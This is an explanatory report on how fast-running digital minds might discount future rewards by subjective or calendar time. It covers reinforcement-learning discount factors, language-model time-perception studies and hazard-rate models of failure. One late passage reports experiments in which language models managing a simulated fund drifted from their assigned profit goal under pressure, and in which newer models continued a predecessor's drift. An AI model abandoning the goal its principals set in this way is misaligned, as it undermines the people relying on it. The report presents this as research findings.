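# Subjective and wall-clock time discounting in fast-running digital minds

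## What changes when a mind discounts by its own clock?

Time discounting means giving a reward less weight the longer it takes to arrive. For humans, it hardly matters whose clock measures the delay, because all human brains run at about the same speed. A digital mind, which runs as software, could think a thousand times faster than a human brain, or ten times slower. Any delay then has two lengths, one in calendar time and one in the mind's subjective time, and a mind that discounts has to use one or the other.

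Suppose a mind running at human speed and a copy of it on hardware 1,000 times faster are each offered a choice between 100 units now and 110 in ten days. The offer is certain, and the units are of something they value for its own sake, so they cannot put them in a bank. The two copies have the same values, including an impatience of 3% a year. In those ten days, the fast copy gets through 10,000 days of thinking, a little over 27 years. Both copies wait for the 110 if they discount by calendar years, but if they discount by years of their own thinking, the slow copy waits and the fast copy takes the 100.

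### Discount functions and discount rates

A discount function gives the weight of a reward at each delay, starting from 1 for no delay. *Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting*, Rasmusen's explanatory note for non-economists, shows how economists usually use it. A person's utility in 2008 is that year's consumption, plus consumption in 2009 multiplied by a number below 1, plus consumption in 2010 multiplied by another such number, and so on. This set-up doesn't fix the function's shape, so the weights could fall steeply at first and then flatten out, or drop to zero after ten years.

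The discount rate is the proportional rate at which the weight falls. If the weight goes from 0.80 to 0.76 over a year, the rate in that year is about 5%. Exponential discounting is the case where the rate never changes, and with a constant rate δ the weight at delay t is exp(−δt). At 3% a year a reward one year off has a weight of 0.970, one ten years off 0.741, and one a century off 0.050. The weight halves every ln 2 / 0.03 = 23.1 years. (These figures compound continuously. Compounding once a year would make the half-life 23.4 years, a difference too small to affect anything below.)

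Exponential discounting is the standard case because the relative weight of two dates depends only on the gap between them. An agent that prefers the later of two rewards a year apart will therefore still prefer it when both are close. This holds as long as the agent measures the gap on the clock it discounts by, since a gap that stays constant on one clock can grow or shrink on another.

People have several reasons for preferring earlier rewards, and most of them don't involve caring less about the future. Money in hand earns interest, a promised reward may never come, and a person who expects to be richer later will get less out of extra money then. Any preference for the earlier date that remains after accounting for these reasons is pure time preference, which means caring less about something only because it is later. *Against Discount Rates* (Yudkowsky, 2008) makes the same distinction,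 rejecting a discount rate in "our pure preferences" but accepting what it calls a pseudo-discount rate, which comes from inflation, the return on other investments or the chance of a catastrophe. One can use this distinction without rejecting pure time preference. It matters more than usual here because interest and catastrophe depend on events outside the agent and may run on a different clock from its impatience. The rates below are rates of pure time preference, and the rewards are certain and cannot earn interest.

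### Counting a mind's own time

Wall-clock time is what ordinary clocks outside the agent measure. Forum writers also call it objective or sidereal time. Subjective time measures the agent's own sequential computation, with one subjective year equal to the thinking a human brain does in a year. The running speed, k, is the amount of subjective time that passes per unit of wall-clock time, so a human has k = 1. An emulation, a program that reproduces the workings of a particular brain, has k = 1,000 if its hardware runs a year of that brain's activity in about 8 hours and 46 minutes.

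A computer can change speed or stop altogether, so k may vary. The subjective time that has gone by at wall-clock time t is then the running total of k:

τ(t) = ∫₀ᵗ k(s) ds

At a constant speed k, a mind accumulates kt of subjective time over a wall-clock time t. If the speed varies, only the total subjective time counts. A mind that runs at speed 1,000 for one day and then stands idle for nine days accumulates 1,000 subjective days, the same as a mind that runs at speed 100 for all ten.

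*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a list of tentative claims by the philosophers Bostrom and Shulman (2023), describes the constant-speed case in words. It gives the duration of an experience as wall-clock time multiplied by speed of computation, and adds that the same computation run in half the time produces the same quantity and quality of experience. It also treats the number of copies of a mind separately from duration, which is why the definition above includes the word "sequential". Ten copies running side by side for a day do ten days of computing between them, but each has waited only one day.

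Participants in an online discussion of utilitarian ethics made an intuitive case for counting by steps of computation. Tomasik (2011), in *Sentience and clock speed*, considered an upload (another word for an emulation) running a thousand times faster than the original brain, so that one second outside is about 17 minutes inside. The upload could finish the morning newspaper and send a few emails while a dropped coffee mug was still falling. Pablo Stafforini replied that the faster machine runs the same program, so a painful experience contains the same amount of pain, only denser in time. Tomasik agreed that if an algorithm for happiness takes 20 steps, those steps matter equally at any speed. But both were discussing how much an experience is worth when it happens, which is a separate question from how much to discount it for coming later. An agent could accept everything they said and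 still discount by wall-clock time.

Felt duration, a third concept, is how long an interval seems to a mind that has experiences. Its name makes it easy to confuse with subjective time. A dull hour seems longer than a busy one, though the brain does roughly an hour's work in each. The passage Tomasik quotes to introduce the coffee mug gives the example of a stimulant drug, which may make thoughts race, so that more time seems to have passed, while the basic speed of neural computation probably stays about the same. So felt duration can change while k stays at 1. It is uncertain whether felt duration also follows k when the hardware changes, and the definitions do not settle this.

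Among animals, k seems to stay much closer to 1 than to 1,000. Tomasik reports estimates by the neuroscientist Jan Karbowski that neurons fire an average of 6.18 times per second in a mouse and 1.68 in a human, a ratio of 3.7. The estimates come from a theoretical model of how much energy brains use, and Tomasik doubts whether firing rate is a good stand-in for the pace of experience.

For software, the limits are mostly financial. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* describes the economist Robin Hanson's prediction that emulated minds would run at widely different speeds depending on their jobs, so that some would live whole lives while others were beginning a single thought. The reasoning is that an emulation running twice as fast needs about twice the computing power but about the same memory, since it has the same brain to store. Slowing an emulation down therefore saves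 money until memory becomes the main cost, after which slowing it further saves very little. Values of k well under 1 are therefore as relevant here as values in the thousands.

The definition's scale is based on the human brain. This works for an emulation, where "the same thinking, faster" has a clear meaning. For a program with a quite different design, somebody would have to decide how many of its steps make up a subjective year, and there is no obvious way to derive that number from the human brain. The arithmetic below works with any fixed scale, but the figures in years depend on which one is chosen.

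### The two rules and how they convert

An agent that discounts by the subjective clock at rate ρ gives a reward at wall-clock time t the weight

exp(−ρτ(t)),

and an agent that discounts by the wall clock at rate δ gives it the weight

exp(−δt).

At a constant speed k, τ(t) = kt, so the first weight becomes exp(−ρkt), which is the second formula with δ = ρk. A subjective rate of ρ is therefore equivalent to a calendar rate of ρk, and a calendar rate of δ to a subjective rate of δ/k. If the speed varies, the calendar rate at any moment is ρ times the speed at that moment, and it is zero while the mind is switched off.

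For the fast copy in the opening example, 3% per subjective year comes to 30 per calendar year, or 3,000%. The figure can exceed 100% because it is a speed of decline rather than a yearly deduction, just as a car can travel at 100 kilometres an hour for one minute. Over a full calendar year, this rate leaves a weight of exp(−30), about one part in ten trillion. The half-life is more informative, since value halves in 23.1 subjective years for both copies, which at k = 1,000 is 8.4 calendar days for the fast one.

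If the same fast mind instead discounts at 3% per calendar year, value halves in 23.1 calendar years, during which the mind does about 23,100 years of thinking. Its discount rate is then 0.003% per subjective year, which makes it almost perfectly patient by its own clock. An agent following either rule could truthfully report that it discounts at 3% a year, but the half-life under the calendar rule is a thousand times as long as under the subjective one.

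The table applies the two rules at a rate of 3%. All its figures come directly from the two formulas, and the fourth column uses the earlier offer of 110 in ten days.

| Running speed k | Subjective rule: equivalent rate per calendar year | Subjective rule: calendar time for value to halve | Subjective rule: present worth of 110 in ten days | Wall-clock rule: subjective time for value to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
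| 0.1 | 0.3% | 231 years | 109.99 | 2.31 years |
| 1 | 3% | 23.1 years | 109.91 | 23.1 years |
| 100 | 300% | 84 days | 101.33 | 2,310 years |
| 1,000 | 3,000% | 8.4 days | 48.38 | 23,100 years |

Under the wall-clock rule, the present value of the 110 is 109.91 at every speed, so every copy waits. Under the subjective rule, copies wait at speeds below about 116 and take the 100 at higher speeds. Only the average speed over the ten days matters under this rule. The mind that works at 1,000 for a day and then stands idle for nine averages 100, so it values the later reward at 101.33 and waits. A copy that ran at 1,000 for all ten days would value the reward at less than half that. An agent that could choose when to stand idle would therefore have some control over how soon a reward arrives in subjective time.

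The row for k = 1 also shows why nobody had to face the question before digital minds came up. At normal speed, the two rules give identical weights at every delay, so no observation of a person's saving or impatience can show which rule the person follows. An emulation of that person would inherit the impatience without any record of whether it followed subjective or wall-clock time.

### What moves further away and what does not

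Much of what an agent wants comes from its own activity, which speeds up along with the agent. So a fast mind that discounts by subjective time is not impatient about everything.

Suppose that proving a theorem takes one subjective year of thought and needs nothing else. By the subjective clock, the proof is one year away at any speed, so its weight is always 0.970. A mind at k = 1,000 finishes it in under nine hours of calendar time but discounts it as much as a mind that takes a full calendar year. A harvest that needs a year of sunlight also has a weight of 0.970 at human speed, but at k = 1,000 it is a thousand subjective years away, and its weight is one part in ten trillion, as before.

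Under the wall-clock rule, by contrast, the harvest keeps its weight of 0.970 however fast the mind runs, while the theorem's weight rises to 0.99997. Speeding up the mind therefore shifts the balance from waiting toward thinking under both rules. The subjective rule discounts outside events more because they take longer to arrive in subjective time, whereas the wall-clock rule discounts the mind's own products less because the mind finishes them sooner.

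Most real projects combine thinking with waiting for something outside the mind. If a project takes T years of subjective thought and then W calendar years of waiting, a mind running at k times human speed faces a delay of T + kW years by its subjective clock and T/k + W years by the wall clock. For example, a project might need a year of thought followed by a year of growth in the field. At human speed it takes two years on either clock. At k = 1,000 it takes a year and nine hours by the wall clock and 1,001 years by the subjective clock. A mind that discounts by its subjective clock would then have almost no reason to start the project, even though it would finish in little more than half the calendar time needed at human speed.

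Smaller dependencies add up in the same way. A human colleague who takes an hour to answer a message keeps such a mind waiting about six weeks. How impatient a fast agent is in practice depends a good deal on how much of its work relies on people, laboratories or anything else that runs on calendar time.

*Rationalists don't care about the future*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives an early worked example of the effect. It describes a hypothetical civilisation that spreads from the centre of the galaxy at the speed of light. Its utility is proportional to the number of stars it has reached, which grows roughly with the square of time. The civilisation lives through Y subjective years in each Earth year (Y is the running speed, k in this report) and discounts exponentially, with value halving every ten subjective years. Its calendar discount rate is therefore Y times its subjective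 rate, as derived above.

The post compares speeds of Y = 1 and Y = 100, but an arithmetic error for Y = 1 hides how much speed matters. According to the post, everything after the first ten years makes up 3.3% of the total value. Recalculating the integral shows that the first ten years hold 3.3% and the later years 96.7%, because the civilisation reaches so few stars in the first decade. The post's figure for Y = 100 is correct, with all but about two parts in 10²⁷ of the value falling in the first ten years. A hundredfold gain in speed therefore moves almost all of the future's value from after the first decade to within it. Half the total arrives within 39 years at Y = 1 and within five months at Y = 100.

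The argument requires that running faster not speed up expansion, so the post assumes that expansion is limited by the speed of light. If a faster civilisation also drew Y times as much utility from each star per calendar year, every year's utility would rise by a factor of Y, and each year's share of the total would stay the same. The post's treatment of the discount rate is weaker. It takes the rate from the return on investment, which roughly doubles money every ten calendar years, then applies it per subjective year without justifying the change. Readers who reject that step can accept the mathematics without concluding that a fast civilisation would not care about its future.

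### The question in the cryonics thread

The earliest plain statement of the problem appears to be a comment in the LessWrong discussion that began with James Miller's *Cryonics Questions* (26 August 2010). Cryonics is the practice of freezing people at death in the hope of reviving them later, and the post tests common objections to it by moving them into other settings. In one, a dying patient can have a life-saving operation by agreeing to captain a ship that travels close to the speed of light. The trip takes one year for the captain and a hundred years on Earth. Miller wanted to show that people who would accept this offer cannot object to cryonics on the grounds that they would wake up in the far future.

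The voyage in Miller's question is an example of two clocks, although the question doesn't involve discounting. The captain's average running speed relative to Earth is 0.01. Suppose a reward is waiting on Earth at the end of the voyage. At a discount rate of 3% a year, its weight at departure is 0.97 if the captain discounts by time on board and 0.05 if by time on Earth.

The analogy with a digital mind is imperfect, since every clock on the ship slows down along with the captain's brain, while in a computer only the mind's speed changes. The analogy does show an oddity of wall-clock time that a participant in Tomasik's thread pointed out. According to special relativity, observers in relative motion disagree about how much time has passed, so any total that uses "objective" time depends on whose clock one picks, though all observers agree on how many steps the mind has run. For computers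 that stay on Earth, the disagreement about elapsed time is far too small to matter.

The question came up in an exchange about charity under Miller's post. One commenter thought it much better to save a few people for billions of years than thousands of people for dozens of years. Another replied that this depended on the discount rate, and that at 1% a year saving the thousands would probably be better. A further reply asked, "By sidereal or subjective time?" and added that if the answer was sidereal, minds on faster hardware could escape most of the loss from discounting.

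A short calculation, which nobody in the exchange did, supports the questioner. Suppose value lies in subjective years lived, and we compare 1,000 people who each live 50 more years with ten people who live more or less forever. At a discount rate of 1% a year, 50 years have a present value of about 39 years, so the thousand people's lives total about 39,000. An endless life has a present value of 1/0.01 = 100 years, so the ten total only 1,000. If the ten run 1,000 times faster (k = 1,000) and we discount by the wall clock, each calendar year contains a thousand years of life, and their total rises to a million, about 25 times that of the larger group. If we discount by the subjective clock instead, their total is 1,000 again, so the choice of clock determines which group to save even though the discount rate is the same.

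The reply favored subjective time. A person frozen for a thousand calendar years would experience no subjective time, so those years would add no discount. A year would count for half only after about 72 more years of ordinary life (72 is a banker's rule of thumb; the exponential formula gives 69). If the person then became an upload, discounting would continue in subjective years. Under wall-clock discounting, the thousand frozen years alone would reduce the weight of everything after them to about one part in 22,000. Other commenters asked how the distinction would affect interest and lending between fast and slow minds.

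One participant disagreed, suggesting that people probably do discount by the calendar. That would explain why so few take an interest in the self that might wake up after cryonics, since they would discount that self for the whole time in the freezer. This is weak evidence, because others who answered Miller gave many other reasons for not signing up, including the cost, the poor odds of revival, how strange other people find it, and the prospect of a life without friends or family. Any of these would keep people away whether they discount by calendar time or subjective time.

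## Which clock do existing artificial agents discount by?

Engineers already build discounting into one kind of artificial agent, and they have to pick a clock when they do. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. A number between 0 and 1, the discount factor γ (gamma), sets how much later rewards count. The program acts in steps, and each further step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, so the total it learns to maximise is

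G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the reward that follows the current decision, R₂ the reward that follows the next one, and so on. The formula contains no seconds or years. With γ = 0.99, a further 100 steps of delay cut a reward's weight to 0.366 of what it was, whether those steps take a second or a week.

In reinforcement learning, a step is one decision by the agent, so the default clock counts the agent's decisions rather than wall-clock time. This clock matches subjective time as long as every decision takes the same amount of computation. If a chess program thinks ten times longer than usual about one move, more subjective time passes, but the program still applies the discount factor γ only once.

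The default comes from a simplifying assumption. De Asis and Sutton (2024) point out in *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning* that many algorithms assume the environment waits for the agent's action before anything else happens. A chessboard waits however slow the player is, so there is no second clock to measure the delay by. But a robot's surroundings keep changing while it chooses an action, so the number of steps per second matters.

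### The horizon in steps and in seconds

Engineers often describe γ by the agent's horizon, which is roughly how far ahead it looks. A common rule of thumb puts the horizon at 1/(1 − γ) steps. This is the total discounted value of a reward of 1 at every step forever, S = 1 + γ + γ² + … Everything after the first term equals γ times the whole series, so S = 1 + γS, and therefore S = 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, S is 100, so the endless stream is worth as much as 100 undiscounted rewards. Rewards beyond the horizon still count, and in this case about 37% of the total weight lies beyond the hundredth step.

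One hundred steps take ten seconds at ten decisions a second, but only a tenth of a second at 1,000 decisions a second. The table shows what happens to an agent that holds γ at 0.99 as it speeds up, and the last column gives the γ it would need to keep looking ten seconds ahead.

| Decisions per second | Horizon with γ = 0.99 | Weight of a reward one second away | γ needed for a ten-second horizon |
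|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | 0.904 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 1 second | 0.366 | 0.999 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 second | 0.00004 | 0.9999 |

Suppose a robot arm needs one second to reach a cup, and its discount factor γ is 0.99 per decision. At ten decisions a second, the reward for grasping the cup keeps about 90% of its value. At 1,000 decisions a second, it keeps about one part in 23,000, and almost any small reward along the way would outweigh it. Discounting per decision is the subjective rule with decisions in place of subjective years.

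### Holding the horizon fixed in physical time

*Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization* (Tallec, Blier and Ollivier, 2019) distinguishes algorithmic time, the number of steps the agent has taken, from physical time, which passes in its environment. If each step lasts Δ seconds, an agent with a fixed discount factor γ per step has a physical horizon of about Δ/(1 − γ) seconds, which shrinks towards zero as the steps get shorter.

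The correction is to choose γ as a factor per second and to discount each step by γ^Δ. After n steps, the weight is

(γ^Δ)ⁿ = γ^(nΔ) = γ^t,

which depends on physical time alone. The ten-decision agent in the table has a factor of 0.904 per second. If the same agent takes steps of a thousandth of a second, its factor per step becomes 0.904^0.001, or about 0.9999, and its horizon stays at about ten seconds. This is the wall-clock rule exp(−δt) in different notation, with δ = −ln γ as the rate per second. Tallec and colleagues also multiply each reward by Δ. Otherwise an agent that received the full reward at every step would earn a hundred times as much per second simply by taking a hundred times as many steps.

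A fast agent can perform badly even with the right horizon. Programs that use Q-learning estimate how good each available action is if the agent acts well afterwards. When a step lasts a millisecond, the agent can correct a bad action a millisecond later, so all the actions have nearly the same value and small errors in the estimates hide the differences. Tallec and colleagues proved that these differences vanish as the steps shrink towards zero. In their experiments, standard Q-learning methods failed at short time steps even with the corrected γ, while a version that estimates the differences on an enlarged scale worked much better. A fast agent that seems impatient because it neglects distant rewards may therefore have failed to learn about them.

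De Asis and Sutton found a mismatch that remains after the correction. The formula gives the first reward a weight of 1, although it arrives a full step after the decision that led to it, so discounting starts one step late. This does not affect the agent's choices if all steps have the same length, because starting on time would multiply the value of every option by the same factor. It matters when the lengths vary. In one experiment, they used a discount factor of 0.25 per second. At that rate, a reward should have a weight of 0.95 after a 40-millisecond step and 0.25 after a one-second step, but the usual formula gives it a weight of 1 in both cases.

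Their fix is to discount the first reward as well, according to the length of the step that led to it. They tried this on a simulated servo motor learning a reaching task. The steps were meant to last 40, 80 or 120 milliseconds but varied at random, and about one in a hundred lasted around a second. When both versions were properly tuned, the corrected one never did worse than the usual one and sometimes did significantly better, and its advantage was larger at longer steps. A digital mind that discounts by the wall clock and changes speed would face the same problem, since each of its decisions takes more calendar time when it slows down.

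### Choosing a horizon to fit an engine

A study of rocket engines shows how engineers choose a physical horizon in practice. Holme, Rabault and colleagues (2026), in *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control*, trained programs to control a simulated rotating detonation engine, in which combustion waves run around a ring-shaped chamber. The programs adjust the fuel injection pressure to move the engine from one stable number of waves to another. Holme and colleagues first fix a horizon T in simulated time and then set

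γ = 1 − Δ/T,

which is the rule of thumb solved for γ. One of their controllers makes a decision every 10 time units and has a horizon of 100, so γ = 0.9. In a laboratory engine, 100 of these units would last about five thousandths of a second.

Holme and colleagues based the horizons on how fast things happen in the engine. The controller that sets one pressure for the whole chamber has a horizon of 100 because the engine responds slowly to that pressure. Other controllers set the pressure separately in 16 segments and have a horizon of 10, about the time the chamber takes to refill with fuel. Depending on the experiment, these controllers make decisions every 0.25 to 8 units, so γ ranges from 0.975 at the shortest interval to 0.2 at the longest. They report that training went better with a fixed horizon than with a fixed γ.

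Their formula is close to the exponential correction when steps are short compared with the horizon, but the two diverge at long steps. For a reward eight units away, the controller that decides every eight units applies a weight of 0.2, while the one that decides every quarter of a unit applies 0.975³², or 0.44. Both have a horizon of 10 by the rule of thumb, and the exponential version would give both a weight of 0.45. An engineer who wants agents of different speeds to be equally patient should therefore match their weights at each physical delay, because matching their horizons isn't quite enough.

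### Actions that last for different lengths of time

Many agents choose among actions that take different amounts of time, such as crossing a room or picking up a parcel. Semi-Markov models allow for this. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, describes agents that choose an "option", a routine of smaller actions with its own rule for when to stop. Many small steps may pass between one high-level decision and the next.

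If an action lasts d time units, the model discounts whatever follows it by γ to the power d. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* gives the equation, which in slightly different notation is

V(s) = E[R + γ^d V(s′)].

V(s) is the value of the agent's current situation, s′ is the situation that follows the action, and E is the average over possible outcomes. R is the reward the action earns along the way. With options, R is a sum in which each reward is discounted only for the time since the option began.

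Suppose a warehouse robot with γ = 0.99 per second can drive across the building, which takes 30 seconds, or pick up a nearby parcel, which takes three. The model gives whatever comes after the drive a weight of 0.740, and whatever comes after the pickup 0.970. A robot that applied γ once per decision would give both a weight of 0.99, regardless of how long each took.

The equation doesn't specify the unit of time. If d counts seconds, the robot discounts by wall-clock time. If d counts its control program's small steps, the robot still discounts by its own clock, even though it no longer counts high-level decisions. At ten small steps a second and γ = 0.99 per step, the drive takes 300 steps, and the discount weight after the drive is 0.049. At 1,000 steps a second and the same γ, the drive takes 30,000 steps, and the weight is effectively zero. The unit matters even more for agents that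 choose how long their own actions last.

### Language models and token time

A large language model has no setting for γ that anyone could look up when it answers a question about the future, but it does have two clocks. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) calls them token time, the number of tokens (words or parts of words) the model writes, and wall-clock time, that number multiplied by the seconds each token takes. Since a model does roughly the same amount of computing for each token, token time is a rough counterpart of subjective time, and running speed corresponds to tokens per second.

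Wang and colleagues showed six models 300 pairs of chatbot answers of very different lengths and asked which answer in each pair had taken longer to write. The models were right 67% to 92% of the time when they saw only the text, and 93% to 100% of the time when they also saw token counts. To make token count and elapsed time conflict, the researchers then added timestamps showing that the longer answer had taken less time, and treated the timestamps as correct. When the prompt contained both these timestamps and the token counts, the four ordinary models were right only 13% to 49% of the time, so they mostly went by the tokens. The two models built to reason at length before answering were right 94% and 99% of the time.

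Wang and colleagues also found that when a user claimed to be in a hurry, models usually shortened their answers, by an average of 5.5% to 10.6% depending on the question set. This is weaker evidence of a sense of time, because a model could simply associate hurry with short answers.

Knowing that time has passed is less useful to an agent that cannot tell what the delay means. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues tested this ability in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025), using TicToc, a set of 1,864 conversations covering 76 scenarios, from stock prices to published regulations. Each conversation ends with a question that the model can answer from information it fetched earlier or by using a tool to fetch it again. The researchers made three versions of every conversation, with a short, medium or long gap before the last question, and kept the cases where human judges clearly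 preferred one response. They scored 18 models on how often each made the choice the judges preferred. Guessing would score 50%.

The best model scored just above 55% without timestamps, and no model scored more than 65% with them. Most models used the tool more often when they had timestamps, including when the judges thought the old information was still good. They also used it more often in longer conversations, whether or not they could see the time, which suggests that they took the number of turns as a sign of how old the information was. Further training on some of the conversations greatly improved the scores.

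Newer agents can look up the time, but they differ widely in how well they keep to a requested working time. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave agents 222 tasks with instructions to work for a set period, from about a minute to 60 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 did so in only 4%. When the requested time for the same task grew sixteenfold, Astra worked about 12 times as long and Fable 1.9 times as long. In a separate test, *AgentTime* removed time cues from the record of a finished run and asked how long the run had taken. The typical error grew 2.5-fold for Astra and 1.9-fold for Fable.

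Such errors matter because an agent that discounts by the wall clock needs to know the wall-clock time, and may reverse its plans if it gets the time wrong. A language model usually cannot observe its own running speed either. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) gives the example of 200 tokens of code, which might take 4 seconds to generate on one computer and 20 on another, with nothing in the prompt to show the difference. Some companies also sell the same model at several speeds.

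### What measured time preferences show

*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh et al., 2025) asked 12 language models to choose between money sooner and money later, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks. Only two, DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini, became clearly more patient when told to be future-oriented than when told to be present-oriented. These two also differed greatly in speed, and DeepSeek-reasoner took more than 48 hours for fewer than 500 requests. But speed was not part of the prompts, and the models differ in too many other ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of speed.

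*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) reported discount rates between an eighth and a third of those of human controls. The preference was unstable, since writing out its reasoning first made a smaller model more impatient and a larger one more patient. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) found that the small model Qwen3-4B asked for less compensation the longer it had to wait, the opposite of normal discounting, while a larger model in the same family behaved more conventionally. It is hard to assign a clock to preferences that change this much with wording or model size.

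Even stable answers would not show which clock a model uses, because these studies state the delay in calendar units and do not vary the model's running speed. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) uses "in 365 days" where possible to avoid the associations of "in a year", but both phrases refer to wall-clock time. The prompts also describe an offer to the user and ask what the user should choose, so a person running at human speed would experience the delay.

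Running the same prompts on faster hardware would not show which clock a model discounts by. If nothing in the prompt reveals the speed, the model performs the same computation and is just as likely to choose 110 units in ten days over 100 now, as the wall-clock rule predicts. If the prompt said "after you have written ten million tokens" instead of "in ten days", speed would still not affect the choice, but now the subjective rule would predict that result. The model therefore appears to follow whichever rule matches the unit in the prompt.

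A more informative experiment would keep the calendar delay the same, raise the speed at which the model is told it runs, and check whether its choice changes. The answers might still reflect what people have written about time more than any impatience in the model.

### Why an engineer's choice does not settle the question

One can find out which clock a reinforcement learner uses because an engineer set it. Holme and colleagues matched their horizons to the engine, and a chess programmer can count moves because nothing on the board depends on the seconds between them. The chosen γ may not show how much the engineer cares about the future. A longer horizon makes learning harder, as Holme and colleagues explain, because more actions could have earned each reward. An engineer may therefore settle for a shorter horizon that trains well.

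These reasons are sensible for choosing a tool's clock, but they give little guidance to an agent with interests of its own, because the clock that makes it best at an engineer's task may not give the right weight to its own later rewards.

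## Which clock do risk and interest favour?

An agent with no impatience may still have good reason to value a later reward less. In the earlier examples, the offers were certain and the units could not earn interest, so the choices measured only impatience. Few real offers are like that. *Microfoundations of Discounting* (Adamou, Berman and colleagues, 2020) gives the two standard derivations of exponential discounting for money, and neither needs impatience. In one, money that arrives early can earn compound interest in a safe investment until the later date. In the other, the later payment runs a constant risk of never arriving, so its expected value shrinks with the delay. A bank pays interest by the calendar year however fast its customers think, while the clock for a risk depends on what causes the risk.

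### Risks from outside and risks from running

A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that something goes wrong, given that it hasn't yet. At a constant hazard rate h, the chance of reaching time t unharmed is exp(−ht). For example, at 1% a year, the chance of getting through a century unharmed is 37%. An agent that would lose a reward if the danger struck first should multiply the reward by this chance, which is mathematically the same as discounting it at rate h.

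Some dangers depend on calendar time. A war, a long power failure or a broken promise is no more likely in the next hour because an agent thinks faster. Let h_w be the total rate of these dangers per calendar year. Other dangers depend on how much the agent computes. Each step of computation could introduce an error, and each new experience may shift the agent's values a little, until a later version pursues something the present one doesn't want. Let h_s be the total rate of these dangers per subjective year.

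Over t calendar years, a mind at speed k goes through kt subjective years. If the dangers are independent, the chances of escaping them multiply. With impatience ρ per subjective year included, the weight of a reward at time t is

exp(−h_w t) × exp(−h_s kt) × exp(−ρkt) = exp(−[h_w + k(h_s + ρ)]t).

The combined wall-clock rate is therefore h_w + k(h_s + ρ). If the agent's impatience followed the wall clock instead, at rate δ, the total would be h_w + δ + kh_s. The table uses the illustrative values h_w = 1%, h_s = 0.1% and ρ = 0, so its agent has no impatience.

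| Running speed k | Combined rate per calendar year | Combined rate per subjective year | Expected life in calendar years | Expected life in subjective years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.01% | 10.1% | 99 | 9.9 |
| 1 | 1.1% | 1.1% | 91 | 91 |
| 10 | 2% | 0.2% | 50 | 500 |
| 100 | 11% | 0.11% | 9.1 | 909 |
| 1,000 | 101% | 0.101% | 0.99 | 990 |

Running faster raises the risk per calendar year but lowers it per subjective year. At k = 10 the two kinds of risk are equal. Above that speed the running risks are larger, and expected subjective life levels off towards a limit of 1/h_s, or 1,000 years.

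A mind at human speed has a 98.9% chance of still being there to collect the harvest that needs a year of sunlight, compared with 36% for a mind at k = 1,000. For the theorem that takes one subjective year to prove, the higher speed raises the chance of finishing from 98.9% to 99.9%. Risk therefore gives a fast mind a reason to prefer thinking to waiting, as subjective impatience does, though with these figures the effect is much weaker than that of a 3% subjective rate.

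### What is known about running risks

The formula assumes that running risks grow in proportion to subjective time. For hardware faults, whether this holds depends on where the speed comes from. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, or about 0.84 per server per year, for a training job on about 32,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. A mind that became 1,000 times faster by spreading over 1,000 times as many servers would have 1,000 times as many faults per calendar year, but the same number per subjective year. If a better chip gave the same speed on the original server, the number of faults per calendar year might stay the same, in which case they would belong in h_w.

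An interruption need not be fatal, and this job still spent 95% to 97% of its time on effective training. About 5.5% of the interruptions came from numerical problems or silent data corruption, where the hardware returns wrong results without reporting an error. Those faults would worry a digital mind more, because a corrupted memory could be copied into every later backup.

Drift in an agent's goals is harder to express as a rate. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had language models manage a simulated investment fund with instructions to maximise profit, while messages pressed them to favour low emissions instead. Over 30 steps, every model except the old GPT-4o-mini kept to its goal, apart from minor fluctuations. But when newer models took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, several continued its drift. In a related test, they took over a run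 that had legitimately pursued low emissions for a first phase and was then supposed to return to profit. When that phase lasted 16 steps, two of the newer models consistently returned fully to the profit goal within ten steps, but when it lasted 32, only GPT-5.1 did. The content of the history therefore mattered at least as much as its length, so a constant h_s describes goal drift only crudely.

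There is more data on plain failure at a task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a constant hazard roughly explains how success falls on longer software and research tasks. Ord measured time in the minutes a human would need for the task rather than the minutes the agent took, which is close to subjective time as defined here. On this model, an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks should complete a quarter of two-hour tasks, and faster hardware would not raise either rate. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found a similar pattern by counting steps. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, the best-fitting curve had each further step cutting success by the same proportion. In the rest, success held up until a critical length and then collapsed.

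Researchers dispute whether the hazard stays constant during a task. Ord gave up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after a reanalysis by Gus Hamilton in which the hazard appeared to fall for every model. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proved that curves of this kind cannot show such a fall, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose there are equally many hard and easy tasks, and in each hour agents fail half of the remaining hard ones and a tenth of the remaining easy ones. They fail 30% of all tasks in the first hour but only 24% of the remaining tasks in the second, because most of those are easy, even though neither hazard has changed.

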